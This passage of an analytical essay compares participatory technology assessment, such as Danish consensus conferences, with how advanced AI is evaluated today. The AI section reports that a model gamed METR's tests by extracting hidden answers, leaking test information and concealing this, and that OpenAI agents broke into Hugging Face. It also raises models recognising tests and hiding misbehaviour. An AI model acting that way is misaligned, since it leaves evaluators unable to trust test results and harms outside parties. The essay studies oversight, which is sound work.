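Ely and colleagues wanted governments to promise in advance to answer an assessment in detail. Denmark used a weaker arrangement. Between 1987 and 2005, small panels of ordinary citizens studied 24 subjects, from food irradiation to electronic surveillance. They questioned experts in public and presented their conclusions in the parliament building. Politicians were free to use or ignore the reports.

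The Danish Board of Technology organised these "consensus conferences", a form of participatory TA in which lay citizens or affected groups deliberate and report, alongside or instead of experts. According to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, parliament set up the Board in 1986 to encourage public debate about technology and to give independent advice. Organisers in at least 16 other countries have since adapted the method.

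### How a consensus conference works

According to Sclove, the Board chose a subject that parliament would soon have to discuss. It avoided subjects as narrow as the toxicity of one chemical or as broad as a national environmental strategy. A steering committee oversaw the work, and its members might include an academic, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group.

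The Board then advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Usually, between 100 and 200 people applied with a one-page letter. The Board selected about 15 of them who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no special knowledge of or interest in the subject. Panels included office workers, homemakers and refuse collectors as well as graduates.

The panel met for two weekends before the conference. At the first, a neutral facilitator helped members discuss a background paper on the political dispute and draft their questions. The Board used the questions to decide which experts to invite. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, adds that the citizens could pick experts from the planning committee's suggestions. At the second, the panel read more and refined the questions. The experts then prepared short answers in plain language.

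The conference lasted four days and was open to journalists, members of parliament and the public. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes. On the second the citizen panel cross-examined the experts and then dismissed them. The panel spent the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report. The Board provided secretarial help, but the panel had full control over the content. On the last day the experts could correct factual errors but not comment on anything else. The panel then presented its report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, at a press conference.

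Panels at consensus conferences did not have to agree on everything. Danish reports often listed points on which members still differed, and the report of a Dutch conference in 1993 contained separate majority and minority opinions. The method therefore allows some opening up. But the Danish Board sought agreement because a legislature has to settle on one policy, and seeking agreement encourages closing down.

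### What the Danish parliament did with the reports

Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing several laws and budgets. The Danish parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned food irradiation for everything except dry spices. These were substantial decisions, but we cannot tell from their timing alone how many members would have voted the same way without the citizens' reports.

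The conference of May 2003, which Blok attended, had much less effect. It covered environmental economics, including the use of cost-benefit analysis to set environmental policy. A right-of-centre government had adopted the slogan "more environment for money" in 2001 and created an institute that relied largely on such analysis. Environmental scientists and left-of-centre politicians were suspicious of the institute, partly because its director was Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician known for challenging environmentalists.

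Nineteen experts gave evidence, nine of them economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a sociologist and a representative of a conservation group. Much of the discussion of uncertainty concerned missing data, until a natural scientist pointed out that there are some dangers nobody has thought of. The sociologist suggested a discount rate (the rate at which analysts reduce the weight of future costs and benefits) of zero. This would have removed much of the economists' method, and in replying they revealed that they disagreed with one another about the right rate.

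The citizens accepted environmental economics as a useful practical tool, provided that analysts published the uncertainties, experts from other disciplines helped to design and check the studies, and politicians set the goals. They also objected that surveys of what people would pay to protect nature treat people too much as consumers and not enough as citizens. Philosophers had made similar criticisms for years, but this time economists had to answer them in public.

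The parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the report. Blok thinks this may be because environmental economics had already divided the parties and the government was already committed to it. The Board's project coordinator told him the lack of interest was disappointing and unusual. Blok expected press coverage and discussion among environmental professionals to influence opinion somewhat, but he did not measure whether they did.

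### Trials in the United States

Sclove counted at least 16 American adaptations of European participatory methods between 1997 and 2010. Universities ran nearly all of them as research projects, so most had no connection with a body that could act on the results.

The first on a national scale was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. Its 74 members, from six states, considered the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to enhance human abilities. They read a 61-page background document and met in their own states on two weekends. Between the weekends they held nine two-hour online sessions, where they could question experts. The forum cost about $500,000, not counting research to evaluate it.

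The share of participants who expected the benefits of enhancement to exceed the risks fell from 82 percent beforehand to 66 percent afterwards, a change of about 12 people in a group of 74. All six state groups had serious concerns about whether government regulation would be effective, and five gave treating disease priority over enhancement.

The organisers described these results at a congressional briefing. Sclove sees signs that the forum may have influenced a 2009 Senate bill on nanotechnology research, which called for "deliberative public input" in decisions. Even if he is right, this wording was about increasing participation and included none of the participants' views on enhancement.

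A smaller trial in Boston in 2006 had a more visible effect. Fifteen residents, including a truck driver, a lawyer and an employee of a youth detention centre, discussed biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies. They recommended keeping the results out of medical records unless the person gave permission. They also suggested that companies use the data to develop less toxic chemicals, an idea that academic researchers later judged important and new.

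California, the first state to establish a biomonitoring programme, used the panel's statement in workshops on the programme's design. This is better evidence of influence than the Senate bill, because Californian officials had a programme to design and could use particular recommendations. NASA also had missions to plan when organisers held citizen forums on asteroid missions for it in 2014.

### Knowledge, attitudes and decisions

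Participation could teach people something, change their attitudes, or change what officials decide. The evidence is strongest for learning. Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, cites several evaluations which found that lay people can understand complicated expert evidence and use it to justify their own positions.

People outside the panels may have learned something too. The Danish Board paid for more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and polls in 1995 found that about 35 percent of Danes were familiar with consensus conferences. That is impressive for an advisory procedure, though some of those people may not have known what any of the conferences concluded.

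The evidence on attitudes is more mixed. According to Hennen, participants sometimes change their minds and sometimes do not. Sclove cites a 1991 European Commission study of the wider public, which found that more Danes than citizens of other European countries understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy. He attributes this to the conferences and local debates. But Danes may have supported the policy because parliament had made it stricter, or Denmark may have held conferences because its citizens were already used to such debates. The last explanation gets some support from Joss, who concluded in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998) that participation is more likely to be effective where civil society is strong and articulate.

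Effects on decisions are the hardest to establish. Joss surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament. Sclove reports that most were appreciative and that several eagerly took conference reports down from their office shelves. Keeping the reports shows that these members valued them, but not that the reports changed how they voted. Joss concluded that participation helps elected institutions assess technology but does not replace their own assessment.

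The EUROPTA project compared 16 participatory assessments in Europe. Hennen, who wrote up its findings on impact, argues that researchers should look less for direct influence on decisions than for "resonance", meaning that people in the political debate take up some of the results. In these cases, resonance was weak when interest groups had already taken firm positions and a decision was close. It was stronger when people were still looking for ways to define the problem, as with sustainable development in the late 1990s.

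The organiser's position also mattered. Universities that held exercises on their own initiative got little response. The Danish Board and its Dutch counterpart, the Rathenau Institute, did better because they had a recognised role as advisers and worked in countries where politicians expected the public to be involved.

These findings fit the 2003 conference, when the Board had the right standing but the government had already made its choice. They also fit the American trials, most of which had no official client. But 16 cases is a small sample, and resonance is easier to achieve than influence. A citizens' report has resonance if a politician quotes it in a speech, even if the politician then ignores its advice.

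### Sclove's case for participation

Sclove argues that citizens have a democratic right to take part because technologies affect them and are paid for with their taxes and purchases. This argument alone could support leaving the matter to elected representatives, and Sclove accepts "effective representation" as an alternative. But he adds that only a handful of members of Congress have time to learn about any emerging technology, and that legislators cannot know what their constituents will think about developments that have not happened yet.

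Sclove also thinks lay people are better than experts at discussing values, because an expert who talks about right and wrong risks looking unprofessional and a refuse collector on a panel does not. The Danish panel on genetically engineered animals in 1992 feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals, and eventually other people, as objects. The same panel saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields, so its moral objection did not make it hostile to the technology in general. This example supports Sclove's argument better than his complaint about OTA's hidden values does, because it shows what a lay panel can add to an expert report.

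Sclove's main example of the value of local knowledge comes from Canada, where in the 1970s the government asked Thomas Berger, a judge, to examine a plan for a gas pipeline through the northern wilderness. His inquiry heard experts in formal sessions and also travelled 17,000 miles to 35 remote settlements, recording the testimony of nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian people. Inuit hunters added to what biologists and engineers knew about oil spills and about ice scraping the seabed. Experts tended to treat the pipeline as a single project, while residents insisted that other industries would follow it. Berger's report helped persuade the government to reject the original route.

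The inquiry is strong evidence that experts can miss things that residents know. It is weaker evidence for consensus conferences, which recruit people with no special knowledge of the subject. Nobody in Boston had experience of the biomonitoring programme comparable to an Inuit hunter's experience of the sea ice, because the programme did not exist yet.

Sclove adds that participatory exercises take between 2 and 12 months, less time than a typical OTA study takes. They are quick partly because the panel relies on existing expert work. If nobody has studied the question, the panel must wait or guess, which is why Sclove wants expert and participatory assessment used together.

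His boldest claim is that TA's continued growth in Europe after OTA closed is "something of a natural experiment". He says European assessment contributed to tighter control of chemicals and greater caution about genetically modified food. But Europe and the United States also differ in their parties, courts and industries. Denmark also passed its restrictions on food irradiation and genetic screening while OTA was still open, so OTA's closure cannot explain why the two countries differed on these issues.

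### Can fifteen people speak for the public?

Fifteen people are too few to represent a population statistically. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, a random panel of 15 has about a 46 percent chance of including none of its members. The Board could reduce this problem by balancing the panel, but it could choose only from people who had answered an advertisement or invitation.

Hennen replies that a panel is meant to show what citizens might think once they had studied the evidence. An opinion poll about a new technology, by contrast, accurately measures uninformed reactions, because most people who answer it have never thought about the technology. Members of one Austrian panel decided that they could not speak for the general public because they now knew much more than it did. Hennen takes this as a sign that they had understood their role.

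This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a minister cannot claim public support from one panel, because another 15 people might have studied the same evidence and reached a different view. Repeating the exercise with other people is a partial check on this. Hennen cites a study by Dryzek and colleagues of seven citizens' juries and conferences on genetically modified food. All seven emphasised precaution and wanted restrictive regulation, contrary to the wishes of scientists and industry. Agreement among seven panels is much better evidence of informed opinion than one panel's report.

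The study is also evidence that organisers cannot always get the answer they want, though they do influence it. In 2003 the Board's information material assumed that environmental economics would become more important in Denmark. Blok thinks this helped to produce a conditional yes, because outright rejection would have looked politically naive.

Individual experts can have a similar effect. Parts of the sociologist's testimony reappeared almost word for word in the citizens' report. Hennen is right that learning from an expert is not a distortion, though some critics would say that the sociologist had displaced the citizens' own view. Hennen argues that nobody has a lay view of a complex technology that is independent of all expert knowledge, and that the most "authentic" lay perspective would be that of someone who knew nothing about it. But because the panel deliberated in private, Blok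 could not tell whether the sociologist had the best argument or was just the best speaker.

Hennen compares badly run panels with scientific fraud, which nobody treats as proof that peer review is useless. He wants critics to separate poor management from faults in the method itself, and he trusts an organisation publicly committed to independence more than a contractor working for a ministry. Using such an organisation would help with biased selection and steering, but the organiser would still choose the subject, as even an honest and independent board has to.

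### Advice, acceptance and cost

Around 2001, the European Commission began to talk about democratising expertise while still pursuing the same goals of growth and competitiveness, so critics accused it of using participation to win acceptance for its existing plans. Hennen largely agrees. He expects citizens' involvement to remain subordinate to economic policy, but he thinks that officials who have promised to consult people put themselves under some democratic pressure.

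Sclove's own arguments show how hard it is to separate public influence from market research. He recommends participation to companies as a cheap way to learn how the public may react, citing Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology firm. In the early 1990s it re-evaluated its research strategy after a citizens' report deplored engineering animals to suit factory farming but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. Citizens have some influence if a company changes its research because of their report, even if the company also profits, but none if it changes only its advertising.

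Hennen's replies draw on a theory of advice from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas rejected two models. In the first, politicians choose the goals and experts tell them how to reach them, much as Brooks proposed in 1976. In the second, experts decide everything. He preferred a third model, in which values and technical knowledge are each revised in light of the other through public debate. Hennen concludes that TA needs some kind of participation, but in giving advice rather than making decisions. Citizens on a panel are free to raise any concern because their conclusions do not bind anyone.

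If that is the purpose, critics should not condemn a panel because parliament did not follow its advice, just as they would not condemn an expert report for that reason. But organisers should tell participants how little power they have. Delvenne and Parotte argue that theories of deliberation like Habermas's have led TA into an impasse, and they draw attention to theories of democracy that value conflict. Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, points out that citizens also intervene in technology without being invited. A protest group can choose its own subject and continue after an organised exercise would have ended, but it doesn't have to listen to the other side.

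Cost is a less serious objection. Sclove estimates that a typical European consensus conference costs about $290,000, or $18,000 for each of 16 participants. The American forum of 2008 cost about $6,700 per participant. World Wide Views on Global Warming, which gathered some 4,000 people in 38 countries on one day in September 2009, cost about $900 per participant. The events with lower costs per participant reached more people, but the global one gave them only a single day, compared with seven or eight at a consensus conference. Only the global event, at $3.5 million in total, cost more than a typical OTA study. But even a cheap panel is poor value if nobody who could use its advice reads it.

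### Why the Danish and Flemish bodies did not last

*Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century*, the Wilson Center's April 2010 press release for Sclove's report, described 18 European TA agencies as "flourishing". Around 2012 the Danish Board lost its status as a parliamentary body, and the government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, decided to close the Flemish parliament's TA institute.

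*Broadening, Deepening, and Governing Innovation*, by Van Oudheusden, Charlier and colleagues, uses innovation policy to explain how technology assessment changed in Flanders. Since the 1980s, Flemish assessors moved from early warning to working with groups such as trade unions, and then to interactive exercises. Each change accompanied a new generation of government innovation policy. The assessors sometimes resisted the prevailing ideas about innovation and sometimes accommodated them. An institute in this position is vulnerable, because a government that wants faster innovation may see little use in an adviser that questions it, and may not need a separate institute to repeat what its own innovation agencies say.

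European governments' spending cuts after the financial crisis may have mattered in both places. But they do not explain why these bodies seemed expendable, just as the need to save money did not fully explain why Congress chose OTA for cuts. In Denmark, the 2003 conference had already shown that the Board could do its work properly and still fail to get a discussion in parliament.

The Danish case counts against one of Sclove's arguments. He thought OTA closed partly because it had no citizen participation or public outreach, and so never built a broad constituency that cared about its survival. The Danish Board had both, as well as an international reputation, but these did not protect its status. People who take part in one conference, or hear about several, may think well of an institution without being willing to campaign for it.

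The loss of two institutions does not mean that participation had failed, just as OTA's closure did not show that its reports were bad. Van Oudheusden and colleagues note that TA was expanding elsewhere in Europe at the same time. But EUROPTA had found that citizens' reports got most attention when the organiser had a recognised role in advising politicians. If citizens' influence depends on that role, politicians can remove it by withdrawing the role.

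## How is advanced AI assessed today?

The company that builds an advanced AI model usually makes the first assessment of it, whereas the Danish panels worked for a public board that had no product to sell. Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Outside researchers test some models before release, governments have commissioned reviews, and one American state will require audits from 2028.

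The basic tool is the model evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators may ask a model for dangerous instructions and see whether it refuses, or give it a programming task that would take a skilled person all day. In red-teaming, they try to trick it into bypassing its safeguards. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some also set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised to add protection.

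### How Anthropic rated its own model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave no overall rating, but it reached one verdict on each of the main dangers:

- It treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons (a threshold called CB-1), but not novel ones (CB-2).
- Its internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of its own AI development for a sustained period.
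- It saw no sign that the model could develop new methods of cyberattack.
- It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, as "low".

The summary also covers more ordinary harms, including poor answers on child safety, mental health and elections. Throughout, Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 mainly with its other models. Similarly, an aircraft maker could report that its new SST was no louder than its last one. That would be useful, but it would not show how the SST compares with a train.

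Anthropic chose the questions, set the thresholds and judged the answers, so it has the same conflict of interest that Brooks saw in agencies that assessed their own projects. It can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated ones for AI research and novel weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but anyone comparing a new verdict with an old one has to check whether the threshold changed.

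The "low" rating for misalignment depends on an argument that the risk report divides into eight claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone noticing. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A reader who accepts all eight claims can accept the rating. A reader who suspects that models often know when they are being tested, and behave better as a result, will regard good behaviour in tests as weak evidence and may think that nobody knows how high the risk is. An opened-up rating would be "low if models seldom recognise tests, unknown if they often do". The full report helps the sceptical reader find the claim she doubts, but the system card's summary gives only a one-word rating.

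Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, records that the company had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents. This is some evidence that the company is willing to revise a favourable conclusion, although outsiders still have to trust it to decide how much an incident should count.

### Why METR got three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

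METR, a nonprofit research organisation, tests models from several developers. In June 2026 it tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it submitted work containing code that revealed information about hidden tests.

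METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how one set of results can produce such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30 percent, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the evaluators discard the four attempts that involved cheating, it succeeds on 50 percent of the remaining six, and its horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70 percent, and its horizon is longer than 20 hours.

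Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The top of the range for the middle estimate is more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The choice among them depends partly on what someone wants to know, so more data would narrow the ranges but would not settle it. An employer deciding how long a job to give the model would count cheating as failure, because she would not get the work she asked for. A security officer might be more interested in the cheating itself, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test takes some skill.

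METR still did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol posed the danger that mattered most to it, which was that the model could fully automate AI research or meet the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR was therefore more open about its measurement than about its conclusion. That is reasonable if the other evidence is sound, but readers who distrust OpenAI's scores have less reason to accept the conclusion.

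METR also found the misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing what it had done, and had reported incidents to METR. This suggested that the company would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought that a traditional test before release could not establish whether such a model was safe or just good at deception, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

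### What outside testers may see and publish

METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 had a narrower purpose. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR's capability tests used five tasks, and its researchers had access to the model for ten business days. They did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

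METR did this work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

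The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, tests models before release when developers agree to give it access. In 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, checked whether its safeguards held, and compared it with other models. They reported findings in each area but gave no overall verdict on whether the model was safe.

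In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated, but had only six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

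Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four organisations as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
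- Apollo Research will ask whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that. On paper, these terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than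 the June agreement protected METR's.

The critics mainly object that OpenAI limits what the assessors can look at. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

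Von Arx has the stronger argument about Altman's promise. An employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would have less access than other employees. But the new arrangement is better than ten days with a finished model, because METR and Goodfire can examine training while OpenAI can still change it.

### What governments ask for

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is the most comprehensive of the official reviews. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it creates and how people can manage them. The risks range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report describes disagreements and gaps in the evidence, and it does not recommend particular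 policies. This is close to the restraint Brooks wanted from assessors, though the report rarely gives numerical probabilities for the harms.

In April 2025 GAO published a technology assessment of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The assessment covered the technology's environmental and human effects and policies that might improve them. Akin Gump's *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) lists five human risks that GAO concentrated on: unsafe systems, poor data privacy, weak cybersecurity, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. GAO found that estimates of the effects varied greatly because data were missing. Like OTA, it offered several policy options and described their drawbacks, such as the time and money needed to get many public and private bodies to agree.

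Unlike a review, the European Union's AI Act gives officials legal powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can therefore investigate questions that a developer would have preferred to avoid, but the law does not require anyone to compare a model with other ways of meeting the same need.

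American federal rules are mostly voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government about a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The review is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity and national security, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains.

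In September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The accord contains no penalties and does not specify what the auditors must test, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

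Illinois is the first US state to require audits of companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Its law, SB 315, covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. From 2028 at the earliest, an independent auditor will check every year whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

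The Illinois auditor will have more independence than a developer assessing itself, but much of what it checks will be the developer's own framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects that every framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, but a developer could still choose lenient thresholds, follow them exactly and pass the audit. Comparable laws in California and New York do not require such an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

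These assessments differ in who sets the question, what they consider and what they report:

| Assessment | Who sets the question | Effects considered | Alternatives considered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic | Severe misuse, misalignment, faster AI research, harm to users | Mainly the company's other models | One verdict per danger |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, within the access OpenAI gave | Ability at software and research tasks | Other models | Three conditional figures, then one judgement |
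| UK institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two government bodies, with the developer's consent | Abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software; safeguards | Other models | Findings in each area |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and each assessor | Misalignment and safeguards | None announced | Separate reports, still to come |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and expert authors | Misuse, malfunctions and wider social effects | Ways to manage risk | Review of evidence and disagreements |
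| GAO on generative AI | The requesters and GAO | Environmental and human effects | Several policies | Options with drawbacks |
| EU AI Act | The law and the Commission | Systemic risks | None required | Findings on risk and compliance |
| Illinois audit | The law and the developer's framework | Catastrophic risks | None required | Yearly compliance audit |
| White House accord | The companies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models exceeding their permissions | None required | Auditor's report to a board committee |

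### Does AI assessment start from the model?

Seven of these nine assessments begin with a particular model or the company that makes it. The other two, the international report and GAO's study, begin with a whole class of technology, which makes them what Brooks called generic assessments. None begins with a social problem and evaluates whether AI is the best way to deal with it.

Suppose a city wants to shorten the wait for mental health care. It could hire more counsellors, extend a telephone helpline or pay for a chatbot built on Opus 5.5. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that its results on mental health were comparable to those of Opus 5. This helps the city judge how the model answers people in distress, but not whether they would do better with a counsellor or what each option would cost. A problem assessment would start with the waiting list and might conclude that the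 city did not need a chatbot.

Developers can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and that Anthropic, for example, cannot compare its model with every alternative in each of them. Anthropic also knows less about a city's waiting list than the local health department does. These limits explain why a system card does not contain a problem assessment, and they suggest that a public body with a problem to solve should do one. The official reviews also start with the technology, which these limits do not explain.

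The interpretation that AI assessment starts from the model is less certain beyond these nine prominent assessments of frontier AI. They do not cover how hospitals, schools and employers choose among products, and some of these institutions surely compare AI with other options. EU law will also require public bodies, among others, to assess how certain high-risk AI systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them. Such an assessment starts from a use and the people it affects, which is closer to starting from a social problem. But the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027, and the assessor would still begin with a system that someone wanted to use.

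A wider American review is under way. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the force will work with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The participants from outside the companies could raise effects that no system card covers. But Trump also told the force to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI, which makes it harder for the force to recommend using less AI.

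### Results that expire

The tests that most closely resemble real dangers are often the slowest. In mid-2025 Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with biology laboratory work. One group could use AI and the other had only ordinary internet access. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the whole series of tasks. By the time they published the trial in February 2026, developers had released more capable models.

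The trial is still valuable because researchers observed people handling equipment, while a written test would have measured only what a model knows. It provides evidence about the models of mid-2025 and about how misleading written scores can be, but it can't show that Opus 5.5 is safe. A second trial could also be out of date by the time it is finished, since people need weeks to do the laboratory work and researchers need more time to analyse it.

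Quicker tests also become outdated as AI systems improve. Language models did poorly for years on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only about 5 percent of them in 2024. In December of that year, the company's o3 model scored about 76 percent, and about 88 percent with more computing power. The organisers released a harder set three months later. METR's time-horizon tasks have a similar limit, since METR considered 270 hours far beyond the range they could measure reliably. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes the general problem as systems evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

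A new test does not always solve this, because it may measure the wrong thing. In November 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-question tests can miss what a model does over a longer conversation. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, but that the tests still had limits.

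Waiting for better evidence can make an assessment out of date. Anthropic published the system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. An assessor who worked on one model at OTA's pace would probably finish after most users had stopped using it.

Tests just before release have the opposite problem, a version of the Collingridge dilemma. Evaluators can study a real model instead of a prediction, but by then the developer has paid for the training and chosen a direction. A bad result can still lead the company to strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch, but it is much less likely to lead it to spend the money on something else. The White House and Illinois audits cover a company's continuing controls, so they are less tied to one launch. But the Illinois audits will begin no earlier than 2028, and what auditors learn about one model may not apply to the next.

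### The case for narrow tests

For some dangers, a narrow test is what a decision-maker needs. Almost nobody would accept a biological attack in return for faster programming, so an assessor does not need to map people's differing values before asking whether a model would help someone carry out such an attack. OTA's polygraph study was useful for a similar reason.

A narrow test can also lead directly to action. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. A broad report on AI and society would have taken much longer and might have buried the warning among dozens of other effects, as environmental impact statements often did. METR's examples of how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated are also specific enough that OpenAI's engineers can work on them and METR can test for them again.

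A narrow test can still be open about what its evidence leaves uncertain. METR asked a narrow question about GPT-5.6 Sol and reported three answers because the evidence did not support a single answer. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about its CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.1, and a developer in that position can give its verdict and explain what would change it. Such explanations matter more when the danger is severe, because a government unwilling to accept any serious chance of a new biological weapon needs to know how confident the company is in its verdict.

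Narrow tests are harder to justify when nobody has yet identified the danger, or when the danger comes from the way people use many systems together. Mother Jones quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, as saying that researchers lacked "good approaches" for overseeing groups of AI agents. A test of one model working alone could therefore miss what several hundred copies might do together. It would also miss gradual effects on jobs, skills or the concentration of power, which may result from uses that are individually harmless. To assess those effects, an assessor would first have to decide with the people affected what to measure.

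## How could the assessment of advanced AI be broadened and opened up?

Members of the public have already had some say in how an AI model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a test model to follow the rules that had wide support. Roughly half of what the participants wanted matched Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic later added one of their principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

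That was a real effect, but the company had chosen a narrow question. Participants could influence how a chatbot replied, but not whether Anthropic built a more powerful one. The Project has since run Global Dialogues, in which it asks people in many countries about AI, but developers are free to ignore the answers.

### What citizens' assemblies have asked for

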